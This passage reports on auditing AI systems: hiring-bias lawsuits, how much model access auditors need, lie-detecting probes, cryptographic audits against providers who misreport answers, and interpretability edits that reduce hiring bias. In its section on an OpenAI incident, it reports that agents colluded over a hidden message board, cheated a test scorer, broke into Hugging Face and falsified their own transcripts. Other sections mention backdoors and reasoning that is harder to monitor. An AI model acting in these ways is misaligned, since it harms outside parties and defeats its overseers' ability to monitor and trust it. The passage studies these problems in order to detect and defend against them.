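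In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group if Workday's AI features had "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday is contesting both that group and the wider classes the applicants have proposed. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says those classes could include millions of people who applied to hundreds of employers over six years. Workday also argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent.

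Workday's argument is somewhat persuasive, because employers do configure the features differently. But it would also undermine the pooled audits that New York accepts. If employers' practices vary too much for a court to consider them together, an individual employer can learn very little from a ratio calculated across all of a vendor's customers.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that an applicant could never obtain alone, but only if someone collected the information. The data Workday gave the applicants contains no ages, so they face the same gap as New York's auditors. More than three years after Mobley sued, the court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, and the March 2027 hearing will not settle that.

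*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a 2026 suit against another maker of hiring software, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that regulates companies that compile reports on people for lenders, employers and others. If Eightfold's scores count as such reports, the company would have to show applicants the information it holds on them and investigate anything they dispute. An employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain a report, and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it.

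The applicants could win on this theory without proving bias. They would get something closer to what CK sought from Dun & Bradstreet, including a chance to correct a false record before an employer rejected them because of it. They would also learn that a score existed, which most of the people who joined *Mobley* have yet to establish. In October 2026, Mills described the case as still testing whether the Act applies to AI scoring tools.

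## How much access an auditor needs

New York's bias audits require only a hiring tool's results. Many auditors would like more access, but companies are reluctant to give it, mainly because of trade secrets and privacy. Researchers and auditors have argued since early 2024 about how much access an audit needs. In November 2026, an experiment measured how much extra access helps in three kinds of audit.

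### Finding harm and finding its cause

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets an auditor only submit inputs and see the outputs, is too little for a rigorous audit. Their main reason is that a modern AI system can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Some faults appear only on inputs that few people would think of trying, such as those containing the hidden trigger for a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave. Testing can therefore reveal faults but cannot prove that a system has none.

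White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's internals as well as its outputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a language model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and search them for pandering. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can test whether a classifier can tell from them if a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, that is much stronger evidence that the model does not pander than finding no examples in conversations.

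Black-box auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks the worst answers, they can't tell whether the model behind the filter is safe. They also can't check whether a little extra training would restore abilities the developer tried to remove, which matters if customers will be able to train the model further. A system may pass a statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, especially if the developer knew about the test.

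Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have outside-the-box information. For example, an auditor who learns that the people who supplied a model's training examples were unrepresentative will know which biases to look for.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms at her own company, rejected all five of the paper's objections to black-box audits in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on the blog mathbabe. She says she does not have to guess at inputs because she uses all the historical records she can get of how a system treated real people, from the company or through a regulator that insists on them.

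O'Neil thinks auditors should determine whether something is going wrong and leave engineers to work out where. For example, an auditor's job is done once they find that an algorithm treats Black patients badly. An auditor who was also paid to repair the system might be tempted to look for faults that are easy to fix. O'Neil doesn't mind what a system's reasoning looks like as long as the system consistently passes a good set of tests, and she considers explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense".

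This is a strong case for judging hiring and lending tools by their results. A tool that wrongly turns away older applicants harms them however it works inside. But O'Neil's method requires more than strict black-box access. It also requires records of who applied and what the tool decided, which are outside-the-box information. These records exist only after a system has made decisions about people, so auditors can't use them to check a new model before its release. Casper and colleagues are also concerned with general-purpose models, which can fail in ways that no record yet shows.

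### An experiment with simulated auditors

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that an auditor needs data and computing power as well as access to the model. A company that refuses to show its model's internals might be able to offer more data or computing power instead. They tested this by simulating audits with different amounts of all three.

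Each simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to predict a property of another model from its outputs or activations. The researchers trained probes with many combinations of resources and tested them on models or conversations not used in training. They ran each combination 64 times to allow for chance.

| Task | What the auditor had to find out | What the researchers audited | Amount of data |
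|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | How far apart a model's average predictions are for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate |
| Altered answers | Whether a reported answer was the model's real response to the query | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model |
| Lies | Whether a language model's reply was a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |

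Probes with the least access received only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical score behind the answer or, for language models, a summary of how probable each word of the reply had been. Further levels added activations from the hidden layers, which lie between a network's input and its output, starting with the layer closest to the output. The researchers varied computing power by using probes with between 500 and 200,000 weights.

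They judged the fairness audits by mean error, the average distance between the probe's estimate and the true gap between groups. Suppose a model approves 30% of one group and 20% of another, so the gap is 0.10. A probe that estimates 0.14 is off by 0.04.

The other two tasks use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

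### Fairness gaps depend mostly on data

More queries cut the mean error of the fairness estimates by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the model's predictions alone were enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

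The likely reason is that a fairness gap is the difference between the model's average answers for two groups. In the example above, an auditor who tests 50 people from each group would typically be off by about 0.09 through chance alone, which is almost as large as the gap itself. With 1,000 people from each group, the typical error falls to about 0.02. Seeing the model's activations for the original 100 people does little to reduce the error that comes from testing so few.

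New York's published audits also support O'Neil's position, because their main problem was poor data, which access to the models would not have fixed.

### Altered answers and lies require a look inside

In the second task, the developer sometimes reported an answer that was not the model's response to the query. Probes given only yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries, because a "refuse" looks the same whether or not the model produced it for that applicant.

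Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the score behind the prediction added 0.08. The last hidden layer added 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer retains information about the input that later layers lose. They also think a developer would find it much harder to fake matching activations in several layers than to change a single answer. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

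Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.69. That figure includes probes with very little data, so a well-equipped auditor would do better. Still, access to every layer does not guarantee that an auditor will notice.

An audit that relies on the answers a company reports is vulnerable because the company could misreport them. O'Neil's historical records offer some protection, because the people in them know whether they got the job or the loan, and an auditor could ask a few of them. An auditor can't check answers produced specially for an audit this way, because there are no applicants who could confirm them.

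For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies by language models. A user asks whether a statement is true or false, and separate instructions tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

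| Access | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internals. Access to one layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company that wants to limit what it reveals could therefore show an auditor only one layer with very little loss of accuracy, at least for lies of this kind.

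The benefit of full access varied between models. Probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma using only the text of the reply, but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Full access raised these scores by 0.08 and 0.21 respectively, so a rule that suits one model may require too much or too little access for another.

These scores are all for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. On other kinds, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. In some of these, a model denied knowing the answer to a question after the user had stated a harmful intention. In others, it claimed the opposite of what it normally says about itself. The probes did worst when a model chose a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. On those lies they scored 0.49 for Meta's Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

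More transcripts usually made this problem slightly worse for probes that could see hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that these probes had partly learned to recognise when a model was following an instruction to lie. A company whose chatbot misleads customers about refunds presumably did not instruct it to, so such a probe might well miss those lies. For an auditor of such a chatbot, the drop to 0.67 matters far more than the difference between 0.90 and 0.92.

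### How far the results apply to commercial systems

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five numbers as input and hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and all the data was synthetic. A résumé screener built on a language model reads free text and is vastly larger, so its error figures and pattern of useful layers can't be expected to be the same.

The reasoning behind the two main results seems to apply to larger models. A fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, regardless of how the model produces them. An auditor can also learn very little from a yes-or-no answer alone about how the model reached it, however many inputs the model has. But a real auditor may know from other sources what the answer should have been, and the simulated auditors did not.

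The result about computing power probably applies least to real audits. The researchers trained their fairness probes on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps they knew, and no real auditor has such a collection. An auditor would just calculate the two averages and subtract, which takes almost no computing. Some of the benefit of a larger probe may have come from learning to do that calculation.

The lie detection results come from real language models, but these were much weaker than the best models of late 2026 and were tested on a benchmark rather than on customers' conversations. Other methods might also detect lies better with the same access. The experiment therefore shows the minimum auditors can achieve, and it does not rule out a good way to detect lies from text alone.

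An "auditing game" reported by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025 comes closer to what Casper and colleagues have in mind. Teams had to find an objective hidden in a language model. As Goyal and colleagues describe it, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while a team that could only send the model queries did not. This is good evidence that some faults are hard to find from outside. But because the successful team also had the training data, the comparison does not show whether it needed to look inside the model. With only a few teams, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result.

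White-box access does not always help so much. In a 2026 study by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, which Goyal and colleagues also cite, lie-detecting probes with access to a model's internals only slightly outperformed those without it.

### Hiding the audit from the provider

An auditor may be able to catch altered answers without seeing any activations. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) propose hiding from the provider which of its answers the auditor will read.

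A recent example involves Meta, which runs a public library of the advertisements on its platforms. In 2025, Reuters reported that the company had tracked which search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams there. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. The regulators saw a cleaner library, although Meta had not started filtering scams systematically.

The proposed audit has three steps:

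1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of test cases that represents the people the system will judge.
2. The provider runs its model on every case and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the answers, so that it can't change them later without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of the cases, retrieves only those answers and calculates the fairness gap.

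The third step uses a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, and the provider's server combines it with the whole table of answers and returns an encrypted result that only the auditor can read. The server processes the entire table each time, so the provider does not learn which answer the auditor wanted. The auditor learns nothing about the other answers. One request to a one-gigabyte table took about a tenth of a second, so speed should not be an obstacle.

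The auditor also slips in a few check cases whose answers are already known from elsewhere, for example from using the provider's public service as an ordinary customer would. If the provider reports something different for one of them, the auditor has caught it. Suppose the provider has altered a share s of its answers, the auditor has k check cases, and each has a probability q of going unrecognised by the provider. The chance of catching the provider is

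1 − (1 − q × s)ᵏ

Godinot and colleagues applied this to a model trained on the data behind COMPAS, the reoffending tool. A provider that knew which 1,389 cases the auditor would read could hide half of the model's gap between racial groups with 39 false answers (2.8%). If the auditor's cases were hidden in a set of 2,778, the provider would need about 156 false answers (5.6%), because it would have to alter answers throughout the set. With q at 0.8, hiding the cases raises the chance of detection from 37% to 60% for 20 check cases, and from 68% to 90% for 50.

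The proposal also roughly doubled the detection rate on the other datasets, but some of the rates started low. On a collection of social media posts where the smaller group made up 8% of the cases, 50 check cases raised the rate from 1.5% to only 2.8%. When one group is small, a provider can hide a gap with a few false answers, and the auditor's check cases are unlikely to include any of them. All these rates were calculated from formulas, and no real provider has tried to get around the proposed checks.

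Godinot and colleagues describe their method as a proof of concept. The provider knows the full set of cases and can alter its answers across all of them, though at a greater risk of being caught. If the set does not resemble the system's real users, passing the audit is weak evidence of how the system treats them. Somebody must also have the power to make the provider take part, and New York's auditors lack that power. Still, the method suits hiring and lending well, because it reveals no more of the provider's answers than an ordinary black-box audit.

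### Trade secrets, privacy and theft

Companies have sensible reasons to limit access. Someone who steals a model's weights has the model, and could use a powerful one to cause harm. Training data and logs can contain personal information. Goyal and colleagues note that even black-box access carries some risk, since researchers have used ordinary queries to extract training data and infer parts of a model's design.

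Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can examine a model without taking a copy of it. A company could let them run their own tests on its servers through an interface that never releases the weights. Auditors could develop these tests on a mock version of the model before submitting them to run on the real one. But some combinations of results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so the company would need a way to object to particular requests, and someone would have to settle disputes.

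Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities this way, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under contracts that restrict what they may disclose, and American law regulates their independence. Casper and colleagues add that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

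These measures address concerns about theft fairly well. They do less to address concerns about trade secrets, because an auditor who never takes anything out of the building may still want to publish what they found. The Court of Justice faced a similar problem in CK's case and ruled that a regulator or court should decide what to disclose. Most AI audits have no such third party, so the company and the auditor have to agree on what can be published.

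In practice, white-box access is mostly limited to insiders. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists the access that different groups typically have. A company's own teams can examine everything, trusted outside auditors get partial access, and independent researchers and users can only send queries. Regulators have somewhere between partial and full access.

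### The investigation at OpenAI

An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows what terms an outside reviewer can get after a serious incident. In July, AI agents taking a hacking test at the company broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages. Many had been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to cheat the program that scored the test.

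OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's premises, after an original plan of two |
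| Questions | Seven agreed questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request |
| Excluded topics | Among others, OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat |
| Records | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| The main model involved | No access |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but not the general terms of the investigation |
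| Payment | None, apart from free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |

The researchers still learned a lot. About 1,200 agents had used the main message board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. Some agents had worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and the researchers found small-scale examples of this in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

How much the researchers could establish depended heavily on the data OpenAI gave them. At first they received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much broader search. To check how complete this set was, the researchers took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents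 in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. They say the extra visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

The researchers also needed a lot of computing power, because many transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days. OpenAI raised their usage limit for its models tenfold. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models involved in the attack, did most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that some had deliberately given misleading accounts.

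The researchers could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a reasonable precaution, but it prevented outsiders from testing how the model would behave in a different situation. The agreement also excluded that question, as well as how the behaviour had arisen in training.

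OpenAI thus controlled all three of the resources that Goyal and colleagues varied, as well as the questions and the final text. METR reports that OpenAI's staff were forthcoming and that, except where noted in the report, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. It also admits that its researchers knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

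OpenAI did not have to invite anyone. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's law on advanced AI models covers only a narrow range of incidents and did not even require the break-in to be reported. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it also engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

### Auditors by the end of the year

Since the incident, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would welcome outside evaluators working inside their companies. In September 2026, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators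 could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. By the same date, each is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have an independent committee of the board review their compliance.

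Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. None of the dated commitments covers what the auditors may examine, how much data and computing power they will have, or what they may publish. Each auditor will probably have to negotiate those terms with the company paying for the audit.

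## Finding and removing hiring bias inside language models

Outside auditors can rarely examine a model's activations, but an employer that runs its own copy of a language model can both examine and change them. Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this kind of access in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* to reduce racial and gender bias in models that screen job applicants. They first had to find the bias, because the usual tests showed almost none.

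Researchers test language models for hiring bias by giving them pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and pronouns. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most or all of the difference in the model's answers. Karvonen and Marks repeated such tests and then made them more like real hiring. In one set of tests, they used 111 real résumés from IT workers. They gave the model each résumé under names suggesting a Black or White man or woman and asked whether to interview the applicant. They measured bias as the gap between two groups' interview rates. Since both groups had the same résumés, a model that ignored race and gender would have a gap of about zero.

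Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences and told the model neither to favour nor to harm disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest set out principles of fair hiring. The main results are averages over all four instructions.

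To make the prompts realistic, Karvonen and Marks added an employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

### What realistic details changed

The study's four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had racial gaps of about two percentage points or less with the simple prompts. Adding text from Meta's careers page to the prompt raised the gap for one of them, Mistral Small, to 11 points. Three commercial models that run on their providers' servers (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer just yes or no. The largest average gap in the study was 12 points, and the gap reached 15 for some combinations of model, company and instruction. Gender gaps were generally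 smaller.

Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The gap was about as large after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity, a possible explanation, from Meta's page. Text from Palantir, a software company, produced gaps in the same direction. The researchers did not establish the cause.

The gaps were also hard to predict. When the prompt included Meta's text, asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the measurable racial gap, but adding the demand for top candidates brought it back. An employer that tests one prompt therefore cannot assume that a slightly different one is safe.

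An 11-point gap can matter legally. In the realistic tests, Mistral Small accepted about 40% of applicants overall. If it accepted about 45% of one group and 34% of the other, the impact ratio would be 0.76, below the four-fifths guideline. New York's pooled audits could easily miss such a gap if it appears only when one customer pastes its own careers page into the prompt.

Removing names from résumés does not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added a line about membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same two cities and have broadly similar academic standing. A college can signal things other than race, such as prestige, so this result is less clear evidence of racial bias than the one for names.

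All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and the best models of late 2026 might have larger or smaller gaps. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions, which a real screening prompt would normally include. The study is better evidence that simple tests can miss bias than of how much bias employers' tools have now.

### Plausible reasons for opposite decisions

Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning in conditions where the models' decisions showed a statistically significant gap. They searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They also looked closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and again found no mention of either.

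One of these résumés describes about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military. When the résumé had the name Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the applicant's core skills would transfer to a private company and recommended an interview. When it had the name Todd Baker, the model counted the same government background and a lack of experience at modern technology companies against the applicant, and recommended rejection. A recruiter who read only one of these assessments would have no reason to doubt it.

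Written reasoning can omit the real reason for a credit decision in the same way. Karvonen and Marks suggest that such reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems that a model can solve only by working through steps. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can produce a plausible justification for either answer. The researchers could detect the bias only because they could compare two decisions on the same résumé.

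### Editing the activations

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. Their method treats an activation, which is a long list of numbers, as a point in space, and looks for a direction in that space that separates two groups:

1. Run the model on many texts about people from two groups, such as Black and White applicants, and record the activations.
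2. Average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. Scale the result to length 1 and call it v.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along v, and take the midpoint, m, as the neutral value.
4. When the model screens a real applicant, replace each activation h by h − ((h·v) − m)v.

The term h·v is the activation's position along v, found by multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and adding up the results. The formula moves every activation to the neutral position along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

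Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the first group's average is (3, 2) and the second group's is (−1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so v = (1, 0). Along v the two averages are at 3 and −1, so m = 1. An applicant from the first group has the activation h = (3, 4). Then h·v = 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, which is 2 more than the neutral value, and the edit gives

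(3, 4) − 2 × (1, 0) = (1, 4)

The activation for an equally qualified applicant from the second group might start at (−1, 4). The edit moves it to (1, 4) as well, leaving the second number, which might reflect experience, unchanged. The rest of the model then receives the same numbers for both applicants.

In the second step, the researchers also divide each number in the difference by its standard deviation, which gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot anyway. They remove a race direction and a gender direction together, in every layer and for every token (a word or part of a word). In early trials, they set the position along v to zero instead of the neutral value, and the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers.

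The edit reduced the gaps to less than one point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them, including those with demanding selection standards. The directions also worked on real résumés, which is encouraging because Karvonen and Marks had calculated them from invented scenarios. The race direction reduced the gap between colleges too, which is the best evidence that the models were responding to race there and not just to prestige.

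The edit had some side effects. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of applicants accepted in the realistic tests:

| Model | MMLU score before and after | Applicants accepted before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
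| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias. That seems doubtful for the smallest model. If two groups are the same size, closing a 12-point gap by raising the lower group adds only six points to the average. Closing two such gaps, one for race and one for gender, would add no more than 12 points, but this model's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points. The edit probably made the model more likely to accept candidates from every group. In the simple tests, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

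An employer would therefore have to check both the gap and whether the edited model still picks people who do the job well. The study has no data on the second question. It also covers only Black and White applicants and only men and women. An employer worried about age or disability, as in *Mobley*, would have to find and test separate directions for those.

### What "where a property resides" can mean

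It is tempting to say that race "resides" in the direction v and that the edit takes it out of the model. That statement runs together three findings, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Someone can read the property from the activations at a certain place in the model.
- Changing the activations at that place changes what the model does.
- The model holds the property only at that place, so deleting it there deletes it altogether.

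Karvonen and Marks have good evidence that changing these directions changes hiring decisions. They do not show that the model represents race only in these directions, and they say they did not try to remove every association with it. They also edited every layer at once, so their result does not identify any one layer as the source of the bias.

If a probe trained on a model's activations can tell the gender of new applicants, the activations contain that information. This is unsurprising, since the résumé includes a name. The model might still ignore gender when it decides. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists four common failures in the field, one of which is to show that a concept can be read from a network's activations and then report that the network computes it.

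Activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects its behaviour. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and lets the model finish. With the résumé above, one could copy a layer's activations from the Tamika Williams run into the Todd Baker run. If the answer changed from no to yes, that layer would be carrying information that affects the decision. Copying a different layer might also change the answer, so patching one layer does not show that the others lack this information.

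A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that breaks a model's activations down into parts, called "features", that people may be able to name. It is trained to reconstruct each activation by combining a few features from a dictionary that can have a million entries. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that trigger it. If a feature labelled "female applicant" is active on a résumé, this is evidence that the model's activations contain the applicant's gender. To learn whether the feature affects the decision, the researcher still has to change it and see whether the decision changes.

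Karvonen and Marks briefly tried to use autoencoder features to predict which models would be biased. Models in which more features related to race or gender influenced the answer seemed to have larger gaps in the realistic tests. But the researchers had few models and many possible ways to analyse them, so they could have found this pattern by chance. Their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

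None of these methods can easily show that a model represents a property in only one place. That would require searching the rest of the model for the property, including in forms the methods cannot recognise.

### An early test with facts

People often took a successful edit as proof that researchers had found where a model stores something. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on simple facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

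The researchers located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of". The researchers add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then copy activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few neighbouring layers at a time. If copying some layers raised the probability to 0.462, it would have restored about half of the lost probability. Layers that restore a lot of the lost probability carry information about the fact.

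The researchers compared these results with those from ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights in one layer. For example, it can make a model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. ROME's developers had used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, ROME should work best in the layers that tracing identifies.

Tracing where a model stores a fact did not help predict how well an edit to a given layer would work. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. The editing method ROME almost always succeeded in layer 6, its usual setting, even though tracing located many of the facts in other layers. Edits to layer 6 worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing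 did locate there.

Hase and colleagues then tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, where knowing its location might seem more useful. The tracing results never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. A likely reason is that information builds up as it passes through the layers, so a change in one layer can override what others contribute. The researchers concluded that tracing shows where the model carries a fact as it processes a sentence, which is a different question from where an edit will change the output.

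The study used short English sentences and two models that are very small by current standards, so its figures may not apply to bias in a modern screening model. It still gives good reason to be careful with claims about where in a model bias is located. If an employer reduces a gap by editing a layer, it has shown that the edit works, but it needs more evidence to say that the bias came from that layer.

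### Simpler tools and rival explanations

Later research has also raised doubts about whether sparse autoencoders are worth the effort when someone already knows what to look for. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared them with simpler probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the most promising method using one set of examples and scored it on another. They did this once with only simple methods and once with autoencoder probes added.

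When data was plentiful, the selection procedure chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered average accuracy. The autoencoders also gave no average improvement when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. They did worse than logistic regression when examples were mislabelled or when the test texts differed from the training texts. One probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature about materials in scientific experiments, which shows that a feature can have a readable label and still be irrelevant to the task.

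An employer that wants to know whether its model's activations reveal gender should therefore probably start with an ordinary probe. Autoencoders are more useful to people who do not know in advance what they will find. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes them as valuable for investigating transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, but reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of active features, many of them "boring" ones about grammar or particular words. Averaging over a whole conversation turn produced fewer features, which were better at describing the turn overall but worse at distinguishing it from other turns.

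Researchers disagree about whether models even need this kind of untangling. The field turned to autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence and can study most neurons directly. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the neurons they studied are predictable and can be described in a few words.

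Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, part of a research programme at Anthropic. Selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. The researchers also examined models that others had trained to "forget" dangerous knowledge about hacking, and most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Similarly, an employer who says that an edited model no longer "knows" an applicant's race may be wrong, because the edit may have closed the interview gap in every test but left race recoverable in some other way.

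A more fundamental difficulty is that several explanations can fit the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looked for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a computation, in small trained networks. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. Even the field's strict causal tests could not identify a unique account of what the network computed or where. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can differ by any amount on new data.

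In a dispute over a rejected applicant, two experts could therefore give incompatible accounts of the model's reasons, and both accounts could pass the usual tests. It would be easier to settle the dispute by changing the name on the résumé and running the model again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, also recommends combining internal evidence with tests of behaviour. It warns that a partial or incorrect understanding of a model can create false confidence.

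Inspection also has a limit in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that certain models can contain deliberately planted behaviours that no feasible inspection will find, even with access to the weights and training data.

### What Anthropic expects from its own tools

Anthropic's team, one of the best known working on these methods, has adopted more modest aims. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more attention to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

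Anthropic made this change partly because the written reasoning of AI models may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that people increasingly need to find out why a model did something harmful, such as attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up a forbidden action. The answer often depends on what the model was processing internally when it acted.

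Translating activations into text has been one of the more successful approaches, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it. But Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence, and that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to get.

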